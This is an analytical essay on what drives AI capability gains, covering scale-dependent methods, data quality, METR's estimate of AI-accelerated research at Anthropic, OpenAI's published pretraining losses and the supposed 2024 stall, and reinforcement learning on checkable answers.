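The gain from some methods depends on the size of the training run, so progress cannot be divided cleanly between size and method. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts is worth 1.1× in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4× in a run of $10^{25}$.

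Imagine a developer who goes from the smaller run with the old design to the larger run with the new one. Effective compute rises by a factor of 400,000, but the credit depends on which change the accountant considers first:

| Order of the changes | Credit to the method | Credit to compute | Method's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, then compute | 1.1× | 364,000× | 0.7% |
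| Compute, then method | 4× | 100,000× | 11% |

Both rows are correct, because the disputed factor of 3.6 appears only when the developer has both the new design and the large budget. Shapley values split the credit by averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made, which gives the new design about 6%. This average is a convention and doesn't predict what either change would do alone.

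The choice of baseline can cause even more confusion. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models, increasing compute at the historical rate but never changing the design. The developer's methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so the rate of improvement is zero. Someone using the LSTM baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the methods hadn't changed.

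Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve AI software fast enough to set off runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips. The usual way of measuring algorithmic progress overstates the gains that matter for that question. Suppose a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026, and that the 2025 recipe would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the newer model. The usual calculation gives a gain of $10^{26} / (3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3.3. But without extra compute, the company could train a model with the 2026 recipe on only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the 2025 recipe would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5.

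Davidson guesses that companies compare recipes every few months, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons and the bias is small. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data.

Scale dependence also makes it less likely that better methods could sustain progress once compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so even a large improvement in algorithms would have no effect until more chips were available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, assumes the opposite in its main calculation, that a new method helps equally at every amount of compute. The truth is probably in between, since most of the components that Gundlach's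 team tested worked equally well at every size they tried. Methods that help only in large training runs are also harder to discover, because they can look unremarkable in a small test.

### How much comes from the data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different pairings of recipe and text. Because the models had learned from different text, Patel and Han compared their average scores on ten tests, mostly multiple-choice, instead of their losses.

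At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of improvements in data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and improvements in recipes over the same period helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. A formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The text collections changed a great deal in those years. OpenWebText, from 2019, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

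Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply the result directly to large models:

- **Small networks need cleaner text.** A run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may be able to absorb it and still learn from the good parts.
- **Strict filtering leaves less text.** A large run would have to repeat the filtered text dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.
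- **The tests are fairly easy.** Scores are also noisier than loss, although Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.
- **Better designs make larger runs possible.** Many innovations keep training stable or stop a huge run from exhausting the chips' memory. A small run has few of these problems, so the experiment gives little credit for solving them.

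The estimates can now stand side by side:

| Estimate | Period | Includes better data? | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published models | 2014–2023 | Yes | 22,000× | about 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | No | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small networks | 2012–2023 | Yes | 76× | about 1.5× |
| Patel and Han, small networks | 2019–2025 | Yes | 44× | about 1.9× |

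The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, faster than any of these gains. On a logarithmic scale, methods and data together would account for a fifth to two fifths of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this kind nearly tenfold. It also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name, since most of the gain might come from better data.

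### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Those figures describe pretraining before 2026, and the balance may have shifted since. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on the 2020 scaling laws with Kaplan, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

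Kaplan explains, according to 机器之心, that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in capabilities. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP. The disclosure is relevant to policy because laws in California and New York use that figure to define frontier models, and Anthropic had been asking for a lower threshold since June.

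This is strong evidence against the claim that size alone drives progress. If it did, a company could hardly have kept advancing the frontier in 2026, when pretraining loss also fell sharply, while keeping its training runs below a fixed compute ceiling. But the ceiling is high, about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute, and McCandlish did not give figures for individual models, so compute may still have grown considerably. Some of the better methods may also work only in runs this large.

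The ceiling also applies to a single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even if the final model is modest, a company can use a lot of compute working out how to train it.

### AI as a source of better methods

AI systems now do part of that research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much they help. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

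Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

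*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Readers can't examine the reasoning closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

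If the 80% is roughly right, AI must be making the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better methods. If methods used to supply half of its growth, and training compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they used to supply two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
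2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With experiment compute unchanged, labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of 10.

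Anthropic staff have informally reported a factor of about 12. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that the AI model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Engineers were also writing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. None of these figures directly measures how quickly researchers find better methods.

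Cotra's second step assumes that compute for experiments did not rise in response. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

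If AI multiplies labour by $K$ and the company also multiplies research compute by $K$, progress speeds up by a factor of $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from research compute.

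Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, says Tadepalli concedes that the result assumes each additional unit of compute has the same price. If the price rises as Anthropic buys more, it will buy less, and AI deserves more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would return to 80% only if the price rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute.

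Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes serving customers, and research compute could explain an acceleration only if it had grown faster than before.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for AI to cause the acceleration. In Tadepalli's account, the company expands its research compute because AI has made researchers more productive, and much of that expansion would not have happened otherwise. Someone asking what would have happened without AI could therefore reasonably credit it with the gains from both the added labour and the added compute. Separating the two still matters for predicting what would happen without more chips. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of software progress, while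 doubling labour alone raises it by 46%.

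## Did pretraining stall before 2026, and what changed?

If compute and methods both keep improving, each new base model should predict text better than the last. In late 2024, press reports suggested that this had stopped happening, and many readers concluded that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI has since published the losses of its models from those years, so outsiders can now check whether pretraining stalled at that company.

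### The reports of a wall

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some of the company's researchers doubted that it was reliably better at tasks such as coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. In December, The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for the project, each lasting months, and that both had fallen short of researchers' hopes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" but gave no figures.

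That same December, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His view carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and done as much as anyone to promote scaling. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to fossil fuel. He was predicting a shortage of training data, whereas the news reports described models that had disappointed their developers. Commentators often cited these two different problems as evidence of a single limit.

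The reports also left out the losses, which would have been the most useful information. A large model can disappoint because its loss is higher than the scaling law predicted, which would mean that the law had broken down or the run had gone wrong. It can also reach the predicted loss and still seem hardly better to the people who try it. Without the losses, nobody outside the company could tell which had happened.

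OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. He posted both models' answers to five prompts, and most voters preferred GPT-4's answer on four of them. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, while OpenAI's much cheaper reasoning models scored far higher in mathematics. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

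SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

### What OpenAI's losses show

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, and of one unnamed internal model. The company measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training text. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), lists the values:

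| Date | Model | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | −0.073 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | −0.004 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | −0.005 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | −0.028 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | +0.026 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | −0.009 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | −0.005 |
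| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | −0.017 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | −0.023 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | −0.020 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | −0.045 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | −0.022 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | −0.029 |

Progress had slowed, as the press reported. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the loss fell by only 0.025, or about 0.009 a year.

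GPT-4.5 disappointed everyone, but it was clearly better at predicting text. Its loss was lower than that of any earlier OpenAI model, and no model the company released over the following year beat it. Suppose that GPT-4 took about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 about ten times that of GPT-4. The first tenfold increase then lowered the loss by 0.073 and the second by 0.037. Diminishing returns explain part of the difference. If a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, as in the worked example for Chinchilla, each tenfold increase should lower the loss by about 71% as much as the one before, which here would be 0.052. GPT-4.5 fell short of that even though methods had improved for two years, so its training run may well have been a poor one. Still, more compute was continuing to lower the loss.

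The flat stretch also reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. GPT-4.1 came out two months after GPT-4.5 at a small fraction of the price, and its loss was back near GPT-4o's. GPT-5 predicted the test code worse than GPT-4.5 did.

From February 2026 onwards, every release lowered the loss. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in that month. The loss falls by 0.022 a year along the earlier line and by 0.156 a year along the later one, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The later line is based on nine months of releases, while the earlier one averages a fast first year with almost three flat ones. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took a single year, and the pace in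 2026 is only about twice the pace of that year, when pretraining was last plainly going well.

### Why more compute should have brought a slowdown

A scaling law appears as a straight line when both loss and compute are on logarithmic scales, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. On an ordinary chart of loss against date, the same law gives a curve that flattens. Suppose that a company's compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year and that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-a}$. After $t$ years

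$$L(t) - E = \big(L(0) - E\big)\,g^{-at}$$

and the loss is falling at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = a \ln(g)\,\big(L(t) - E\big)$$

The loss falls at a rate proportional to its remaining distance from the floor $E$, so steady growth in compute lowers it more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, $\ln(g)$ would have to be at least seven times as large. A company that had been increasing its pretraining compute fourfold each year would have to increase it at least $4^7$-fold, or about 16,000-fold, in a year, which did not happen. Either OpenAI's pretraining runs had hardly been growing before 2026, or better methods and data lowered the whole curve, or both.

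Nobody has published a floor for the loss on this code, so the table below uses several possible values to estimate roughly how unusual 2026 was. The middle column assumes that after GPT-4, the reducible loss shrinks each year by the same percentage as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The last column gives the increase in effective compute needed to get from GPT-5.2's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's, if a hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss.

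| Assumed floor | Loss expected in November 2026 | Effective compute, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 5× |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 14× |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 48× |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 1,800× |

The expected loss varies far less with the floor than the required compute does. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 and the internal model's 0.732 are both within the range of the middle column. By this rough calculation, OpenAI ended 2026 about where it would have been if pretraining had never stalled. The weak point is the assumption that compute grows tenfold in a normal year, which is a lot. If normal progress is slower, OpenAI has overtaken its old trend.

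### A backlog of research and chips

In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, gw (2026) also favours catching up as the explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. It then fixed whatever had gone wrong, applied all the ordinary improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, and trained several progressively larger models on computing power it had previously been unable to use for pretraining.

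The dates leave room for a few overlapping training runs. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or one built on the same pretraining, which would put five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates usually put the length of the largest runs at three to four months.

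The backlog of computing power could also have been large enough. Training compute usually grows about 4.1 times a year, so a company that missed two years of growth would have about 17 times the compute of its last good run. If the floor is 0.5, that covers the required increase without better methods. But OpenAI has not said how much compute its pretraining runs used, and it also used its chips for other work, such as reinforcement learning and serving customers.

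gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR for leaving it out. Much of the evidence for it is second-hand, and Brockman was talking about his own company's product. Pachocki gives a similar account from the inside, though. According to 日本時事新聞, a footnote to the OpenAI post attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only part of it to automation.

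### How much AI contributed

METR tentatively credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so AI may also have been behind the fall in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI asked its pretraining staff where their ideas had come from and published their answers in a report of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. For GPT-6 Astra, people had come up with every idea that the staff named as important. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and some credited Codex with an important insight.

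The loss fell by 0.105 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, and by another 0.022 with GPT-6.2 Astra. More than four fifths of the fall came before AI supplied any idea that the staff considered important. AI could still have sped up the earlier work by writing code and running experiments, which asking the staff about ideas would not reveal. But AI probably did not start the acceleration, and if its contribution keeps growing, its effect will be clearer in the next few models.

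METR is also less certain about Anthropic than its headline figure suggests. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic says it redacted this evidence to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which suggests that its gains didn't come only from buying more chips.

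### Could the measurement be at fault?

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could explain part of the flat stretch, because OpenAI may not have corrected for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If the number of tokens fell by 5%, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 under the old tokenizer. An uncorrected change would therefore have hidden some of the progress in 2024.

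It would not cause the fall in loss in 2026. Another new tokenizer could, but only if it split the same code into about 17% more tokens, and then the loss would have fallen all at once. Instead, OpenAI's loss fell with each of five successive releases.

The choice of test text is more worrying. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training text. If OpenAI increased the share of code in 2026, the loss on code would fall by more than the loss on novels or news, and a chart based on code alone would exaggerate the overall improvement. Newer models may also have trained on code that uses the same recent libraries and coding habits as OpenAI's own code. In either case, the gains on code would be real but a poor guide to how much better the models predict text in general.

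The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. An unusually hard or easy sample would not have this effect, because OpenAI scored every model on the same code, so all the scores would move in the same direction. But a small sample could still happen to favour recent models. OpenAI could settle much of this by scoring the same 13 models on a few other kinds of text and reporting the loss per character, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

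### Anthropic's loss kept falling

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, so its trend can be compared with OpenAI's. In an update to its analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Each company used its own test text, so the curves can't be used to judge which company's model predicts text better.

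Anthropic's loss curve shows that the stall was at least partly OpenAI's own problem. If prediction had been approaching a natural limit, or useful text had been running out, Anthropic's loss should have flattened in the same years, but it did not. Google also reported progress before OpenAI recovered. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, wrote that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as the team had ever seen, and gave much of the credit to pretraining. Vinyals did not publish any losses, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's curve.

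Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 is harder to explain as a backlog, because no long stall came before it. Giant training runs also can't account for much of it if, as McCandlish disclosed, most of that year's Claude models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each. The more likely causes are better methods and data, found with some help from AI. The two companies may therefore have sped up in the same year for different reasons.

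### Test scores sped up at other times

A sharp break in the loss should affect what the models can do, but according to a METR research note of 5 December, the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break in early 2026. Neither does METR's own index, the MCI, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a change might be slow to appear in the indexes.

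Test scores did accelerate, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, described these three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared in 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss.

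The timing also differs between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) split the capabilities index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, and questions the popular view that coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's test scores therefore began improving faster more than a year before its loss did.

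METR's note offers a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. On both indexes, models can write as much as is useful, so using tokens more effectively can raise the scores while the loss barely changes. METR suggests that the balance between prediction and token use has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Reasoning would have driven the scores up in 2024 and 2025, and better prediction would have replaced it as the source of some of the gains in 2026, with no visible break in the overall trend.

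METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports. Some evidence fits it. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI study of 10 November which found that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Better prediction therefore seems to matter most when a model can't use extra tokens. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, is at least consistent with the hypothesis. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and its scores did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

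If OpenAI's models had kept getting better at using tokens as quickly as before, the fall in the loss should have made their scores rise faster. They did not, so METR's hypothesis can hold only if progress in using tokens slowed at about the time pretraining recovered. OpenAI may have moved researchers and chips from that work to pretraining, or reinforcement learning may have begun to give smaller returns. A direct test would be to give OpenAI's models since 2023 the same problems with a strict limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should be fairly flat until late 2025 and then jump.

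### Inferring a wall from a pause

Extending the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have predicted a loss of about 0.88 for November 2026, but OpenAI's released model reached 0.761. The forecast would have been wrong despite accurate data, because it treated one company's results, from a period when its large runs were going badly, as a measure of what pretraining can do.

Showing that pretraining had stalled would require several well-executed runs of increasing size, preferably at more than one company, with losses increasingly higher than a scaling law fitted to smaller runs predicted. In 2024 the public had only rumours about a few models and no loss figures. Even OpenAI's record, if it had been public in 2025, would have been evidence against a stall when judged by GPT-4.5 rather than the cheaper models released around the same time.

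Extrapolating the recent steep fall in loss is no safer than extrapolating the earlier flat stretch was. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from its internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, the range in which Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear. If most of the fall came from a backlog of research and spare chips, it should slow once OpenAI has used them up. If AI is supplying a growing share of the ideas, the loss could keep falling quickly for longer. The losses of the next two or three large models should help show which explanation is right, particularly if OpenAI also publishes the compute used for each.

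## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning keep the returns coming?

The test scores of OpenAI's models began rising faster in 2024, while the loss of its base models hardly changed. Most of the improvement in that period came from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from letting models reason at length before they answer. Both take computing power, so both could also have diminishing returns.

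### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code with automatic tests. A common procedure goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It draws tokens at random from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward $r$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
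3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar r$, from each reward.
4. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, by moving them in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(\text{attempt}_i)$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem succeeds at least once in only 8% of groups of eight, and a model with a 0.01% chance does so in fewer than one group in a thousand. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and a better base model can learn from harder problems.

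The weights are also zero when all eight attempts succeed, so developers have to keep supplying new problems as the model masters the old ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning "environments", sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can write whatever helps it get there. The network does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, and a hard problem may need far more than one token allows. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can spread the work over thousands of tokens and use earlier results in later steps. Attempts that happen to do this succeed more often, so training makes them more common. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), says that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, including breaking a problem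 into smaller calculations and going back over their work.

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the process in 2025 with a model called R1-Zero, which it had not trained on worked examples of long reasoning after pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the model's average reply grew from a few hundred tokens to around ten thousand, and its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

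### Two new ways to spend computing power

OpenAI introduced the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it reached 83%.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the points on both charts lay roughly on a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. Returns were already diminishing, because each equal gain took ten times as much compute as the one before. The lines also had to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI didn't put amounts of compute on the charts, so outsiders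 couldn't tell how much the next gain would take.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Kaplan's essay of December 2026 compares several models' pretraining losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that models given different tests can share one scale. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

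机器之心 gives these figures from the essay:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The losses are comparable only within a company.)

OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's largest jump came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

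Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. That makes comparisons between the companies unfair, but it can't explain the differences among OpenAI's models.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain required long reasoning, though. Epoch AI's public scores include GPT-4.1, which has the same pretraining loss as o3 but answers without reasoning first. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on the public index, GPT-4.1 137.5 and o3 147.1, so about half of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 appeared without long reasoning. Some of that half could still come from reasoning models indirectly, if OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on their output.

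GPT-4.1 also matched GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 and had a much lower loss. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o may therefore come as much from better training after pretraining as from better prediction, so I would not use it to estimate how much a given fall in loss improves a model.

The same pattern continued in 2026. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss of Anthropic's models fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An internal model from August had almost the same loss as the later Fable 5.2 (0.238 and 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower. These are only two pairs of models, but they suggest that Anthropic was still finding substantial gains outside pretraining two years after o1.

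### How much faster did abilities improve?

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models that don't reason, the best score rose by 6 points a year. At that pace, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken about three years, but OpenAI made it in eleven months.

The speed-up was also less uniform than a chart of the best scores suggests. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace only once, more than a year apart, and each led the industry in turn. The industry's pace did not double with each speed-up, or the frontier would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. On this reading, a developer gets one lasting increase in pace when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, and has no reason to expect a second from the same source.

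The dates don't fit perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, places the start of the faster trend in METR's time horizons in February or March 2024, months before the release of o1-preview. Several models on the faster trend don't reason before answering. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, since developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and reasoning tokens within a few months of one another. Heavier reinforcement learning could have improved non-reasoning models first, which would also fit GPT-4.1's score.

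A more sceptical possibility is that the measurements changed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ because the size of a point on either scale depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. People also choose benchmarks with the current models in mind. A shared flaw in measurement could therefore explain the acceleration in both the index and the time horizons, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that progress sped up.

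I don't think this explains most of the change. o1 solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, and that result doesn't depend on how an index is built. But AIME tests only mathematics, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration also draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on other work may have sped up less.

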